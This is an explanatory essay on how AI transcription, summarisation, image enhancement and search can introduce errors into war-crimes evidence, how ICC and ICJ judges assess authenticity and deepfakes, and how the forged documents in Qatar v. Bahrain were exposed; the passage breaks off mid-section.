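An AI tool that condenses a long transcript to a page has to leave things out, and it may first drop the phrases that show a witness's uncertainty or source, such as "I think" or "my colleague told me". If a nurse says, "I heard a plane. My colleague saw it," a summary that says she "reported seeing a plane" turns second-hand information into an eyewitness account. The summary may also merge two events that she described separately, or put them in a neater order.

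Nobody seems to have published an error rate for AI summaries of war-crimes interviews. Errors are most dangerous when an investigator drafts the witness statement from the summary. The nurse will probably notice a wrong name when someone reads the draft back to her, but at the end of a tiring day she may miss an incorrect "saw". Once she signs, the mistake is part of her own statement, and a defence lawyer can later ask why she changed her story.

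### Why enhancement cannot recover lost detail

An image enhancer takes in a small or blurred picture and returns a sharper one. To see where the extra detail comes from, suppose that a camera has averaged four neighbouring points into a single pixel with a brightness of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255:

(a + b + c + d) ÷ 4 = 100

The four points averaged into the pixel could all have been 100, or two could have been 200 and two 0, which would make a sharp edge. Nearly nine million combinations of whole numbers give the same average. The pixel stores only that average, so no software can work out the original values from that pixel alone. An AI enhancer picks values that resemble the pictures in its training data. The result often looks convincing for a wall, because most walls look alike. But the look of other trucks doesn't determine a truck's registration number, so the enhancer can easily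 turn a blurred 3 into a sharp 8.

Enhancement can also remove things. A small dark patch may be noise or a weapon, and a tool that smooths noise may erase either.

Some adjustments are safer. Brightening a whole picture by the same rule adds no objects. Combining several frames of a video can recover some real detail, because the camera moves slightly between frames and records different points. But a tool that fills gaps from its training data can mislead people who treat the result as an observation. An investigator might search a vehicle register for the number ending in 8, or show the sharpened face to a witness, who then remembers that face. Enhanced pictures may suggest leads, but the original should be the exhibit, and witnesses should see it first.

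### Searching large collections

A search tool that picks a short list from thousands of files can give a false picture of the whole collection, even though it adds no words or pixels. Suppose 100 of 100,000 videos show a certain type of rocket launcher. A tool that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will return 90 correct videos and 999 wrong ones, so about 8% of its results will be correct.

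People can weed out the 999 false matches, but they will never see the ten relevant items that the tool missed. One of those might show the launcher in the hands of the other side. Transcription errors make this worse when the search runs on transcripts, because it misses villages whose names were misspelled and returns sentences that nobody said.

The selection can start before the files reach a prosecutor. For *New evidence, new challenges*, McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026) interviewed 12 current or recent ICC judges. One judge imagined an organisation that receives 15,000 videos and passes on 1,000. If the defence then asks for the rest, the prosecutor, who must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, might not have them.

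### The tools that investigators use

The ICC Prosecutor's Office announced an evidence platform called Project Harmony in February 2023. Opinio Juris' *The Use of AI at the ICC* (2023) lists its planned AI uses, including transcription, translation, facial identification, targeted searches and "image enrichment". The *Office of the Prosecutor Annual Report 2023* (2023) names three parts of the platform: OTPLink, eDiscovery and eVault. OTPLink, the submission system, had an English-only interface, according to Just Security's *Digital Evidence Collection at the Int'l Criminal Court*. In January 2024, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor (2024) thanked Microsoft for partnering on this work.

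These are mostly announcements. The office does not seem to have published the tools' error rates, explained what "image enrichment" does, or said whether someone who speaks the language checks each transcript, all of which defence lawyers would need to know.

Even less is public about other bodies. IIIM (2021), the UN mechanism for Syria, reported that its staff had told the Wall Street Journal how machine learning supported their work. One judge interviewed by McDermott and colleagues suggested that the ICC could learn from it. Many NGOs have rules on AI use, according to Eckard and Schertzer, who doubt that such rules are enough. They also warn that text typed into a chatbot goes to a company's servers. If that text is an interview with a witness in hiding, sending it could be more dangerous than a bad translation.

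The argument for using these tools is that there is so much material. If an office has 10,000 hours of recordings and a person needs five hours to transcribe each hour, the work would take about 28 people a full year. Few offices can spare that many Sudanese Arabic speakers. Without AI, most of the recordings would probably wait in a queue and some would never be heard, so evidence that could convict or clear someone would go unused.

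Defence teams have to work through the same recordings. The ICC Bar Association (ICCBA) lists machine translation and the sorting of intercepted communications among possible uses of AI in ICC cases.

A rough transcript is good enough for deciding which recordings to hear first, but not for quoting. An office can let AI go through all 10,000 hours, as long as a person listens to every passage that ends up in a statement, a report or a charge.

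### A sentence the nurse never said

Suppose an investigator records the nurse in Arabic, in a room beside a generator, and runs the file through a recogniser. Part of the result, in English, looks like this:

| Time | Recording | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | "I was on the second floor when it hit." | "I was on the second floor when it hit." |
| 14:26 | Eleven seconds of generator noise | "The soldiers had left that morning." |
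| 14:37 | "After that I couldn't hear anything." | "After that I couldn't hear anything." |

The extra sentence is fluent, fits the subject and implies that soldiers had been in the hospital. The translator translates it accurately. The summariser then writes that soldiers "were based at the hospital until that morning", and the investigator puts this in the draft statement. A hospital can lose its protection if a warring side uses it to harm the enemy, so a lawyer for the attackers could use this claim in their defence.

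Anyone can settle the question by listening to the original audio, provided that the investigator kept it and the transcript has timestamps. The eleven seconds contain only the sound of a generator. If the office kept only the transcript, its only evidence of the error would be the nurse's denial, which might come years later.

**A log of the tools** shows where to look. The entry for this interview might say:

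> The original of recording N-014 is stored unaltered. Whisper large-v3 transcribed it on 3 December 2026, with the language set to Arabic and no filter for silence. A language model produced the translation and summary. Its name and version are recorded, and all its outputs have been kept. Nobody has checked the work yet.

From the last line, a colleague will know not to quote the transcript. She can use the other lines to transcribe the recording again with the same settings, much as Koenecke and colleagues did. As with a chatbot's reference, a sentence that changes or disappears in the second transcript is suspect, but one that reappears may still be invented. Any check with another recogniser should use one from a different family, since Barański and colleagues found that the Whisper models tend to invent similar phrases.

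OTPLink already keeps a digital chain-of-custody trail, according to the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *ICC Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC announces launch of advanced evidence submission*. That trail could correctly show that nobody altered the nurse's recording, but only a log that also covers later processing would show how the mention of soldiers was added to her statement.

A speaker of the witness's dialect should listen to the recording as well as read the transcript, because the false sentence is good Arabic. Hearing each passage before reading it probably helps, since a printed sentence can influence what people think they hear in noisy audio. The same reviewer can catch *qasf* mistranslated as "air strike" and "heard" changed to "saw".

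The investigator then corrects the statement and goes through it again with the nurse. He keeps the faulty transcript, marked as faulty, in case the defence asks how the draft changed. He also uses the log to find every other interview that the office transcribed with the same settings, and checks those with long pauses first.

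## How international courts decide whether evidence is authentic

Suppose the hospital case reaches the ICC and the prosecutor offers the clip a man filmed from across the street. The judges have to decide whether the clip is admissible, meaning they may consider it, and, if so, how much weight to give it. Authenticity matters to both decisions. A clip that isn't what the prosecutor says it is should count for nothing, but even a genuine clip may count for little, for instance if it shows only smoke.

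At the ICC, three judges hear each trial without a jury and write a reasoned judgment. The court's rules largely rely on them to look at doubtful evidence and discount it. In a jury trial, by contrast, the judge usually considers authenticity before the jurors see an item, because jurors may find a vivid fake hard to forget.

### What the ICC's rules require

The Rome Statute has no test of authenticity. Article 64(9) lets trial judges rule on the relevance or admissibility of evidence. Under article 69(4) they "may" do so taking into account the item's probative value (how far it helps to prove or disprove a disputed fact) and any prejudice to a fair trial. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, judges at the International Criminal Court wrote that probative value can depend on "innumerable factors", including signs that the item is accurate and trustworthy. Judges could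 exclude a synthetic clip under article 69(4) because it has no probative value as a record of the strike it appears to show, but the article lists no checks for them to make first.

Article 69(7) is stricter, but it covers only evidence obtained by violating the Statute or internationally recognised human rights, such as a confession made under torture. Judges must exclude such evidence if the violation casts substantial doubt on its reliability, or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. A deepfake that an investigator innocently downloaded from X would not normally fall under this rule, because downloading it violates nobody's rights.

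Rule 63 of the International Criminal Court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence lets judges assess all evidence freely. Rule 63(4) forbids them to make corroboration a legal requirement for proving any crime, particularly sexual violence, where the victim may be the only witness. The rule also applies to video, so a single clip could legally be enough to prove a fact. Judges can still find a single clip unconvincing, and they usually look for corroboration.

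### The 2010 test

In December 2010, the judges trying two Congolese militia leaders, Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo, ruled on documents the prosecutor had offered "from the bar table", meaning without a witness to introduce them. They asked whether each item was relevant, whether it had probative value, and whether that value outweighed any prejudice.

These judges required the party offering an item to supply evidence of its authenticity, unless the other side accepted it as authentic or it was self-authenticating, like an official document that anyone can get from an official source. For video and audio, they wanted evidence that the recording was original and that nobody had tampered with it. They also wanted evidence of the date or place of recording, since a video's relevance usually depends on them.

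The hospital clip might well fail this test even if it is genuine, because the investigator found it on an anonymous account, without its original metadata, and cannot say whether an earlier copy existed. But a fake would have to meet the same requirements before it entered the record, and the defence would know early on which videos it had to answer.

Other judges also ruled on admissibility during the trial of Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese commander. The ICC's *Decision on Prosecution's request for admission of documentary evidence* (2017) dealt with 192 items after his lawyers had given their position on them. The Leiden Guidelines, a guide to how international courts have handled digital evidence, likewise describe courts admitting a video once someone has shown that it appears authentic at first sight.

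### Receiving everything and deciding later

Many ICC trials now use the "submission approach", in which the judges record that a party has submitted an item and leave its admissibility and weight until the final judgment. They rule earlier only when fairness or a rule such as article 69(7) requires it. *Open-source evidence at a crossroad* (Trevisan, 2022) traces the approach to a 2015 decision in a case about bribed witnesses.

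Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Côte d'Ivoire, and his co-defendant Charles Blé Goudé challenged the approach. Their trial judges had accepted 161 items as submitted, including papers supposedly from the country's gendarmerie. Some were undated or unsigned, or did not name an author. The judges acknowledged that they might need more evidence to determine whether some of the documents were authentic, but postponed that decision.

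In the ICC's *The Prosecutor v. Laurent Gbagbo and Charles Blé Goudé* (2017), Gbagbo argued on appeal that the judges had in effect presumed the documents authentic and left him to prove otherwise. Blé Goudé objected that lawyers would show witnesses documents that might later prove inadmissible, and that nobody could then tell how far those documents had influenced the testimony. The prosecutor replied that she would still have to establish the documents' authenticity by the end of the trial.

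The appeals judges unanimously upheld the postponement. They reasoned that other evidence might later clarify whether a document was authentic, and that the defence could respond to any new information. This fits how investigations work, since a shop's security recording that supports a clip of a hospital might turn up a year after the prosecutor submits the clip.

Blé Goudé's objection still seems a good one, although lawyers for the victims answered that professional judges would know how much weight to give testimony about a document they later excluded. Suppose the prosecutor shows the nurse a synthetic clip in March, and an expert shows in October that it is fake. Even if the judges disregard the clip, they can't find out what the nurse would have remembered without it.

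The approach also makes more work for the defence. In the trial of Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz, a member of the Islamic police in Timbuktu, Mali, the prosecutor submitted 63 public UN documents without a witness. Al Hassan's lawyers objected that the documents relied on anonymous hearsay, and that a UN logo and document number did not show where the information came from. They also wanted the photographers to vouch for the pictures.

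In June 2021, the judges accepted all but one of the documents as submitted and put off ruling on these objections until the judgment three years later. Trevisan argues that the defence was "left in the dark" about which items would count, so it had to answer them all.

### A fake that nobody challenges

Under Rule 64, a party must normally object to an item when the other side submits it. Article 69(3) also lets the judges request any evidence they consider necessary to determine the truth, but they have little reason to use this power on a video that both sides treat as genuine. One ICC judge told McDermott and colleagues that, for efficiency, the court should not demand technical proof of an item that the other party discusses without contesting its authenticity.

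That is sensible for most videos, but defence lawyers may leave a fake unchallenged because it doesn't seem to hurt their client. Suppose the commander in the hospital case admits that his missile hit the building and says he was aiming at a fuel depot next door. His lawyers have no reason to dispute a clip of the explosion. But if the clip is synthetic and shows a second missile arriving 20 seconds later, that invented detail could help persuade the judges that he meant to hit the hospital.

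Deepfakes are a foreseeable risk, but no ICC conviction is publicly known to have rested on one. Research by Anne Hausknecht suggests that in national trials for international crimes, lawyers seldom make authenticity their main challenge to user-generated evidence. They much more often dispute whether it is relevant and what it reliably shows about the accused.

A final judgment might not reveal a problem with a piece of evidence. In a 2025 case against two militia leaders from the Central African Republic, the judges wrote that they had considered every submitted item but would not necessarily discuss each one, which was understandable with nearly 20,000 exhibits. Before closing arguments, judges could at least ask both sides to list the videos that matter to intent or identity and state who filmed each one, so that the lawyers have to consider those videos.

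### The Yugoslavia tribunal and the International Court of Justice

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which began work in 1993, had similarly flexible rules. Rule 89 allowed judges to admit any relevant evidence that they thought had probative value, and to exclude it if the need for a fair trial substantially outweighed that value. Rule 89(E) also let them request verification that evidence obtained out of court was authentic. The ICC's judges can do much the same under article 69(3), but their rules are less explicit about authenticity.

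When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried General Radislav Krstić over the Srebrenica massacre, much of the evidence consisted of intercepted military conversations. *Digital Evidence Before the ICC* (Irving and Rewald, 2025) cites the judgment as an early example of judges looking for corroboration of such material. An intercept operator's notebook is very different from a social media video, but in both cases someone who does not appear in the record has to help establish that it is accurate.

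The International Court of Justice has almost no rules on admissibility. States can submit whatever evidence they like, and the judges decide how much weight to give it. In a 2005 judgment on Uganda's military activities in Congo, the court said it would treat with caution any material prepared specially for the case or coming from a single source. It preferred evidence from the time of the events and from people with direct knowledge.

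The International Court of Justice mostly relies on the opposing state to detect forgeries, as Bahrain did with documents that Qatar had filed. The court can appoint its own experts under article 50 of its statute, but it rarely has. A state usually has archives, a foreign ministry and perhaps an intelligence service to help it examine the other side's documents, so relying on a state to find forgeries is more reasonable than relying on a defence team of five people.

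Relying on the opposing state to challenge evidence works less well when that state stays away, as the United States did for the merits phase of the Nicaragua case. Article 53 of the ICJ Statute then requires the judges to satisfy themselves that the claim is well founded in fact and law, but they have no opponent to point out suspect evidence. The ICJ also has no power to punish anyone for filing a forgery.

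### Videos from Timbuktu

In a footnote to its 2024 judgment in *Le Procureur c. Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz Ag Mohamed Ag Mahmoud*, the ICC considered videos that nobody had formally authenticated and whose authenticity and integrity the defence had challenged. According to McDermott and colleagues, the judges found the videos reliable for four reasons. A witness had identified where some of them were filmed, and a geolocation expert had independently suggested the same places. Another expert had used metadata to determine when the files were last modified. Other videos that the court had authenticated also showed similar scenes.

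None of these reasons would be enough alone. A file's modification date, for example, may not be the date of filming. Together, the reasons were convincing at the time, because faking the scenes in 2012 would have required actors, costumes and access to Timbuktu. One of the judges McDermott and colleagues interviewed said that phone videos from Timbuktu "can't be deepfakes", and expected courts to be much more demanding about videos from Ukraine.

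### Who wrote the Facebook messages?

On 24 July 2025, the ICC convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, two militia leaders from the Central African Republic. The prosecution had submitted about 943 items related to Facebook, including private messages and screenshots of posts. These concerned, among other things, where Ngaïssona was and whether he had coordinated the Anti-Balaka militia.

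A message from Facebook's records may have been written by someone other than the named account holder, or the account holder may have written it and lied. The judges treated these problems separately from whether the records were genuine. They accepted that the material was what Facebook had supplied because it had come through the Irish authorities, and they dismissed the defence's suggestions of tampering as speculative.

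The judges were stricter about authorship. Irving and Rewald report that even data from Facebook itself, including the IP addresses used to access an account, could not establish who had written a post. The judges wanted testimony from the author or another participant in the exchange. IP addresses could not prove where a person was either.

The defence asked the judges to presume that all the messages were misinformation unless proved otherwise. The judges refused and said they would assess them case by case. But they held that a Facebook exchange would have little probative value without a statement from someone who took part in it or knew about its contents.

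The judges accepted phone companies' call records more readily, holding that such records can generally be presumed reliable because companies produce them automatically in the course of business and want them to be accurate. The defence could rebut the presumption with specific examples of irregularities. Even a reliable call record cannot prove who was holding the phone. This reasoning does not extend to a clip from an anonymous X account, since no company produced the clip as part of its ordinary business or has an interest in its accuracy.

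The same trial included false documents made without AI. Four witnesses said they had been child soldiers, and their proof of age included forged or overwritten birth certificates. Heinze (2025) recounts in *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona* that the judges found the paperwork "inauthentic and unreliable". The witnesses also gave impossible timelines, such as fighting alongside commanders who were already dead. One judge dissented and considered the inconsistencies minor.

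The majority refused to rely on the four witnesses for any finding. They also became more sceptical of an NGO's lists of demobilised children, because its staff had judged ages from the same compromised papers. Investigators who discover a synthetic video should likewise re-examine every report that relied on it.

Heinze generally admires how the judges handled digital evidence but worries about their "holistic" method, in which they weigh everything together at the end. He argues that reliability, authenticity and probative value can then merge into an "evidentiary black box", leaving the defence with no clear finding to challenge. This seems right for important items. If the judges say only that a video is reliable in light of all the evidence, an appeal lawyer cannot tell whether they gave much weight to the metadata or ignored it.

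### A synthetic clip before the same judges

Suppose the hospital clip is fake. Someone heard the real explosion, put an old photograph of the street into an image-to-video tool, and posted the result that afternoon. The prosecutor believes the clip is genuine and offers it with the same kind of supporting evidence that the judges accepted in the Timbuktu case.

| Support for the Timbuktu videos | Could the fake hospital clip have it? |
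|---|---|
| A witness recognised the place | Yes, because it shows the real street |
| A geolocation expert agreed | Yes, for the same reason |
| Metadata gave a date for the file | Yes, because someone made it that day |
| Authenticated videos showed similar scenes | Yes, if other people filmed the real smoke |

The clip could therefore have all four kinds of support. A little probability theory explains why they no longer help much:

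new odds that the clip is real = old odds × (chance of the support if it is real ÷ chance of the support if it is fake)

In an example with invented figures, a judge starts out thinking that a clip is equally likely to be genuine or fake. A genuine clip has a 95% chance of matching the street where it was supposedly filmed, and a fake made from a photograph of that street has a 90% chance. A match is therefore only about 1.06 times as likely if the clip is genuine. Four pieces of evidence this weak would raise the probability that the clip is genuine from 50% to about 55%, even if they were independent of each other, which the first two are not.

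The shop's security recording of the same smoke from another angle is much better evidence. If 40% of genuine clips have a match like this and only 1% of fakes do, finding one would raise the probability that the clip is genuine from 50% to about 98%. For the Timbuktu videos, even a location match was strong evidence, because few forgers could have produced one in 2012.

The reasoning about Facebook offers more protection against fakes. If the judges want to hear from whoever wrote a message, they should also want to hear from whoever filmed a video, and an anonymous fake has no such witness. The 2010 test would also help, because the prosecutor could not show that the clip was original. But both approaches would count against a genuine clip if the person who filmed it had died or was too frightened to testify.

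*Old Doubts, New Doubts* (McDermott, Queener and Simon, 2024) describes a fictional hearing in 2022 in which the prosecution tried to introduce a similar video, a clip of an airstrike in Yemen found on Twitter. The defence objected that nobody knew the source, that the metadata was missing, and that someone had spliced two videos together. It also disputed whether an open-source investigator could count as an expert.

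The judge accepted the investigator as an expert and held that other evidence could establish authenticity, including a statement from a doctor who had treated the wounded and the time of upload, which supposedly left no time for sophisticated alteration. A Dutch appeal court relied on the same kind of expert evidence in a real war-crimes case, where people had uploaded the videos on the day of the events or soon afterwards.

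A quick upload is now weaker evidence that a video is authentic. In June 2025, an account posted the fake Evin prison video 48 minutes after the first strike. Quick posting still makes it less likely that someone recycled old footage with elaborate editing, but it is hardly evidence against AI generation.

The doctor's statement has withstood scrutiny better, but it mainly supports the claim that an attack took place. In the hospital case, similar evidence would not support a detail that appears only in the clip, such as the second missile.

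### What twelve judges thought

McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 judges between October 2022 and March 2025, a good share of a court that has 18 judges at a time. Nine had heard the word "deepfake" before, and two of the other three learned it from the interview paperwork.

The judges generally did not think AI threatened the use of user-generated evidence, and only one of the 12 wanted new admissibility rules. Four said explicitly that the court would have to exclude a deepfake, although no ICC rule specifically requires this. One described this as a simple matter of deciding whether the item is fake and throwing it out if it is. The judges also doubted that a lawyer would succeed merely by claiming a video was fake.

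They did have some concerns. One thought the ICC would be a "prime target" for manipulated content, another was sure the court would face a deepfake at some point, and several wanted more training. But they relied heavily on lawyers, both to avoid submitting evidence they knew to be fake and to challenge suspicious evidence from the other side.

The judges disagreed somewhat about who must prove authenticity. One thought the party relying on an item must prove it is real and support it with testimony in court. Another would ask for proof only once there was some doubt, because demanding it for every video would waste time on matters neither side disputes.

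These views are compatible if the second judge means only that the prosecutor can wait to produce proof of authenticity until someone raises doubts. Under article 66, the prosecutor has to prove guilt, and article 67 protects the accused from any reversal of that burden. A defence lawyer who points out that the shadows in a video of a supposed June attack match January should not also have to prove who faked it. However, the prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt only the facts that a conviction requires, not every exhibit, and a video may be only a small part of the evidence for those facts.

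The burden of proof is different when the defence offers a video. Suppose the commander's lawyers produce a clip of him at a wedding 300 kilometres away when the missile was launched. He doesn't have to prove that the clip is genuine, because a reasonable doubt is enough to acquit him. A forger who wants an acquittal therefore has an easier job than one who wants a conviction. The prosecutor needs time to examine the clip and find other wedding guests, so late disclosure would be a problem.

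The judges' confidence may also be out of date. The last interview took place three months before the Evin video fooled the BBC and the New York Times. During one interview, the researchers reassured a judge that it would be rather difficult to make a very convincing deepfake of the kind of video that appears in these trials, especially one that could withstand expert analysis. Since then, experts have disagreed about the Borhan Street video from Tehran, even after examining it closely. Interviewing the same judges again would be worthwhile.

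### Would forensic standards help?

In *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* (July 2026), Quick argued that the International Criminal Court had modernised how it collects evidence faster than how it authenticates it. By October 2024, the court's online submission system had received 74,803 submissions containing over 400,000 files. The court's electronic filing rules require metadata, but mostly to help staff manage documents.

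Quick wants the ICC to expect an acquisition log for each digital item, recording the source device, the time, the tools, the investigator's name and a hash (a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file is altered). Open-source investigators would also have to document their methods well enough for someone else to repeat the work. If wartime conditions made this impossible, they would explain why and record how the file had reached them.

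He reads the existing rules as supporting much of this. He argues that evidence has no probative value under article 69(4) if nobody can show it is authentic, and that the accused cannot meaningfully challenge evidence without records to examine. He even says that a video is not probative in the article's sense if its metadata is gone and nobody can trace its history.

That would exclude a large share of the videos from recent wars, and Quick doesn't propose it. Later in the same article, he says that a phone recording without metadata or a custody record should remain admissible but carry less weight. This position is more convincing because it gives investigators a reason to keep good records without excluding clips from villagers who had never heard of hashes.

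Quick also overstates how strict American law is when he cites it as a model. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party to produce enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party claims it is. A witness who says "I filmed this" may be enough. Quick says the rule requires the party to show that nobody has altered its digital evidence.

Quick's standards would probably have caught some tampering after collection, but they would have done little to detect a clip that was already fake when it was collected, since an investigator can hash and log a synthetic clip perfectly. The cross-checking that the judges trusted and the records that Quick demanded address somewhat different problems, so a court needs both.

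McDermott, Queener and Simon worry that courts could set too high a standard for authenticating evidence. Police forces and governments can afford to keep careful technical records, which courts tend to trust, while survivors often have only a phone. A rule that gave almost all the weight to perfect records could therefore favour the state whose forces carried out the attack.

### The defence needs experts too

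Judges who rely on the defence to expose fakes have to consider whether it can do so. Checking 943 Facebook items from one trial at one hour each would take one person about six months, and those items were only about a twentieth of the exhibits. One judge told McDermott and colleagues that defence teams might not have the resources to go through large collections of videos.

Besides the cost of hiring an expert, a lawyer may not know whom to hire, because open-source investigation has no recognised professional qualification. Groups that collect videos of atrocities tend to look for evidence that supports a prosecution. The analyst who knows a particular city best may already have worked on the case for an NGO that is helping the prosecutor.

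Two judges pointed out that digital evidence can also help the defence. A genuine video of soldiers firing from the hospital roof, for example, would matter a great deal to the commander, but his lawyers would have to find it and may not have the prosecutor's search tools.

Expert evidence is also useful to a court only if the underlying material has been properly introduced. In the 2025 judgment against Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, who led a militia in Darfur, the judges declined to rely on a Facebook expert's evidence because the lawyers had not done this for the material they questioned him about.

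The ICC's regulations offer a partial remedy. The court keeps a list of experts, and judges can appoint one or direct the two sides to instruct one jointly. When a case centres on a disputed video, a joint expert could save money and spare the judges a contest between the better-funded prosecution's expert and whichever expert the defence could afford. The defence should still be able to have its own expert examine the original file, because a joint expert can be wrong.

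### Article 70 and honest mistakes

Article 70 of the Rome Statute makes it an offence to present evidence that a party knows is false or forged. The penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine, or both. The article also covers lying under oath, bribing or threatening witnesses, and tampering with evidence or interfering with its collection.

The ICC used this article against Bemba and four associates, including his lawyer, after his defence team had coached and paid witnesses. In 2018, the appeals judges overturned the convictions for presenting false evidence, but not those for corruptly influencing witnesses. They held that the offence of presenting false evidence covers false documents and similar exhibits, but not calling a witness who lies. It would seem to clearly cover a lawyer who knowingly submits a deepfake.

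The knowledge requirement is difficult to meet. An analyst who believes the synthetic hospital clip is real commits no offence by adding it to the file, and neither does a prosecutor who submits it with the same belief. An investigator also commits no offence by relying on a transcript without realising that the software added a sentence about soldiers that nobody said.

In the Central African case, the defence asked the judges to exclude evidence about child soldiers under article 69(7). It alleged that witnesses and intermediaries had made a concerted effort to present false evidence, and that the prosecution had been "wilfully blind" to signs of this. The judges refused, holding that only actual knowledge of the fabrication would prevent the prosecutor from relying on the evidence, a requirement they took from article 70.

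Heinze thinks the judges were too strict. Article 69(7) doesn't mention knowledge, and he would exclude fabricated evidence in such cases even if the prosecution was merely indifferent to the truth. He still agrees with the result, because the judges found no link between any failure by the prosecution and the way it had obtained the evidence.

The distinction between excluding evidence and punishing people is useful. Imprisoning someone for an honest mistake would be unjust and would frighten NGOs away from submitting evidence. But a false video harms the accused equally whether or not the prosecutor knew it was false, so judges can disregard it in either case. They could also reasonably give less weight to other material from a team that ignored obvious warnings.

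In December 2025, the Prosecutor's Office published a policy on cyber-enabled crimes. The policy treats article 70 as covering offences committed by digital means, as well as more familiar ones such as bribing a witness. Someone who broke into an evidence server and replaced a genuine video with an altered one would be an obvious candidate for prosecution.

An outsider who makes a deepfake and uploads it to the court's submission system is a harder case. A prosecutor could argue that he is interfering with the collection of evidence, even though he is not a party presenting it. No ICC judgment seems to have settled the point. The policy explains how prosecutors intend to use the law, but it cannot create a new offence or remove the need to prove intent.

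Catching honest mistakes depends on duties such as disclosure. Under article 67(2) of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor must give the defence any material that may affect the credibility of prosecution evidence. If an analyst notices that the trees have no leaves in a video of a hospital supposedly filmed in June, the prosecutor must give her note to the defence, even if her colleagues still think the video is real. This works only if she recorded what she noticed and someone can find the note among thousands of files.

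Sometimes people discover a fake only after the trial. Under article 84 of the Rome Statute, a convicted person can ask the ICC at any time to revise a judgment if decisive evidence turns out to have been false, forged or falsified. At the ICJ, a state must apply for revision within six months of discovering a decisive new fact and within ten years of the judgment.

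## How forged evidence was exposed in earlier international cases

International courts received false evidence long before anyone could generate it with AI, and a few cases left a public record of how it was discovered. The fullest record comes from *Qatar v. Bahrain* at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). That case was about territory and sea boundaries rather than war crimes, but the judges faced a familiar problem because one side relied heavily on old documents that they could not easily check themselves.

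### Eighty-one documents from one archive

Qatar and Bahrain both claimed the Hawar Islands, just off Qatar's coast, which Britain had awarded to Bahrain in 1939. Qatar took the dispute to the ICJ in 1991. On 30 September 1996 it filed its main written argument, called a memorial, and attached 81 letters, maps and court judgments from its ruler's archive.

The collection was unusually helpful to Qatar. It included 19 letters and maps apparently from Ottoman officials, and 14 letters apparently from regional rulers or their representatives. Qatar used them to argue that its neighbours had long accepted its claims. Another 17 letters supposedly came from Sir Charles Belgrave, the British adviser to Bahrain's ruler, and his staff. Qatar cited these as proof that Belgrave had used bribes and threats to fabricate evidence for Bahrain.

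The documents were easy to submit because the court has almost no rules on admissibility. A state must attach certified copies of the documents it relies on, but certification shows only that a copy matches the paper the state holds, not that the paper is genuine.

Bahrain told the court on 25 September 1997 that all 81 documents were forgeries. Its letter, in Bahrain's *Correspondence* (1997), gives only one side's account, and Bahrain stood to lose territory. Bahrain wrote that neither it nor any expert it had consulted had heard of the documents before, and that Qatar had never used them in earlier negotiations or when Britain decided the dispute. Qatar later replied that it had filed two of them in 1992, at an earlier stage of the case, and that Bahrain had not commented on them.

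### Looking where the letters should have been

Most of the letters were neither to nor from anyone in Qatar. A genuine letter between two Ottoman officials should have left some trace in Istanbul, and a genuine letter from Belgrave to a British agent should have left some trace in London or Bahrain.

Bahrain's researchers therefore searched 12 archives in seven countries: Bahrain, England, France, Germany, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They spent almost nine months looking for originals, carbon copies, microfilm, entries in correspondence registers, and mentions in other documents. Bahrain also contacted the supposed writers and recipients, or their surviving relatives. It found no trace of any of the 81 documents.

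Failing to find a document in an archive is weaker evidence of forgery than it may seem, and the same applies when checking an archive number that a chatbot may have invented. Historians working for Qatar pointed out that the catalogues of the main Ottoman archive in Istanbul covered only a third of its contents, and that the archives in Baghdad and Basra had lost material in the First World War.

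But it is harder to explain why all 81 documents left no trace. Suppose nine out of ten genuine letters of this kind had disappeared from every other archive. If the losses were independent, the chance that none of the 81 left a trace would be 0.9 to the power of 81, or about one in 5,000. The losses were not fully independent, because one fire can destroy a whole archive, but these documents should have left traces in several countries.

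### Dead correspondents and a gift-shop seal

Bahrain also asked historians to examine the documents, at first without telling them that it suspected forgery. This was a sensible precaution, because experts who know what their client hopes to find may find it too easily. According to Bahrain, each of them independently concluded that the documents he or she had seen could not be authentic. The errors included these:

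- Five documents were letters to or from people who were already dead on the date of the letter.
- The supposed author of a 1937 letter would have been ten years old. He was still alive, denied writing it, and had not joined Belgrave's office until 1955.
- Fourteen letters between senior Ottoman officials were in Arabic instead of Ottoman Turkish.
- Twelve documents were to or from the "Vali of Hasa", meaning the governor of an Ottoman province called Hasa. No such office ever existed.
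- Ten documents carried seals with dates 10 to 30 years later than the documents themselves.

British officials had sometimes mistakenly called the Ottoman official in Hasa a vali. Bahrain thought the forger might have learned about the Ottoman Empire partly from British sources and copied the mistake. It compared the error to a modern American official calling himself the governor of San Francisco.

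Forensic examiners found that many of the documents were on reused paper, such as old Ottoman forms and blank pages torn from books. Bahrain's letter includes a photograph of the backs of two documents, dated 1870 and 1873. Their torn edges fit together, and a line of Ottoman Turkish runs from one to the other. This match does not prove forgery by itself, because both documents supposedly came from the same man, who could have kept half a sheet of scrap paper for three years.

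In a more convincing match, an islander's statement, two Bahraini court judgments, and a letter from Bahrain's ruler and Belgrave were all on pieces of a single sheet of paper. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for all these people to have shared it.

After the letter, Peter Tytell, one of Bahrain's forensic examiners, noticed some sealing-wax kits while walking past a gift shop in The Hague. He bought the seals that resembled those on the documents and found that their impressions matched. The English manufacturer later confirmed that its seals had made the impressions on eight of the Ottoman documents, which bore nineteenth-century dates. It said it had designed and marketed the collection in 1990 and 1991.

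An expert at the College of Arms, England's heraldic authority, found that nine documents dated between 1867 and 1945 carried a version of the royal arms designed for Queen Elizabeth II in 1956. One document from 1867 also had a Royal Air Force pilot's badge, although the air force was not founded until 1918.

Qatar added the 82nd document on 31 December 1997, three months after Bahrain's challenge. It was a sheet with two maps dated 1876 and 1883, but Bahrain's experts found a seal on it that included the date 1926.

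### What Qatar's own experts found

Checking the documents took time partly because Bahrain first needed the originals. It asked for them in May 1997, and the first batch reached the court at the end of August. Qatar never found six of the originals.

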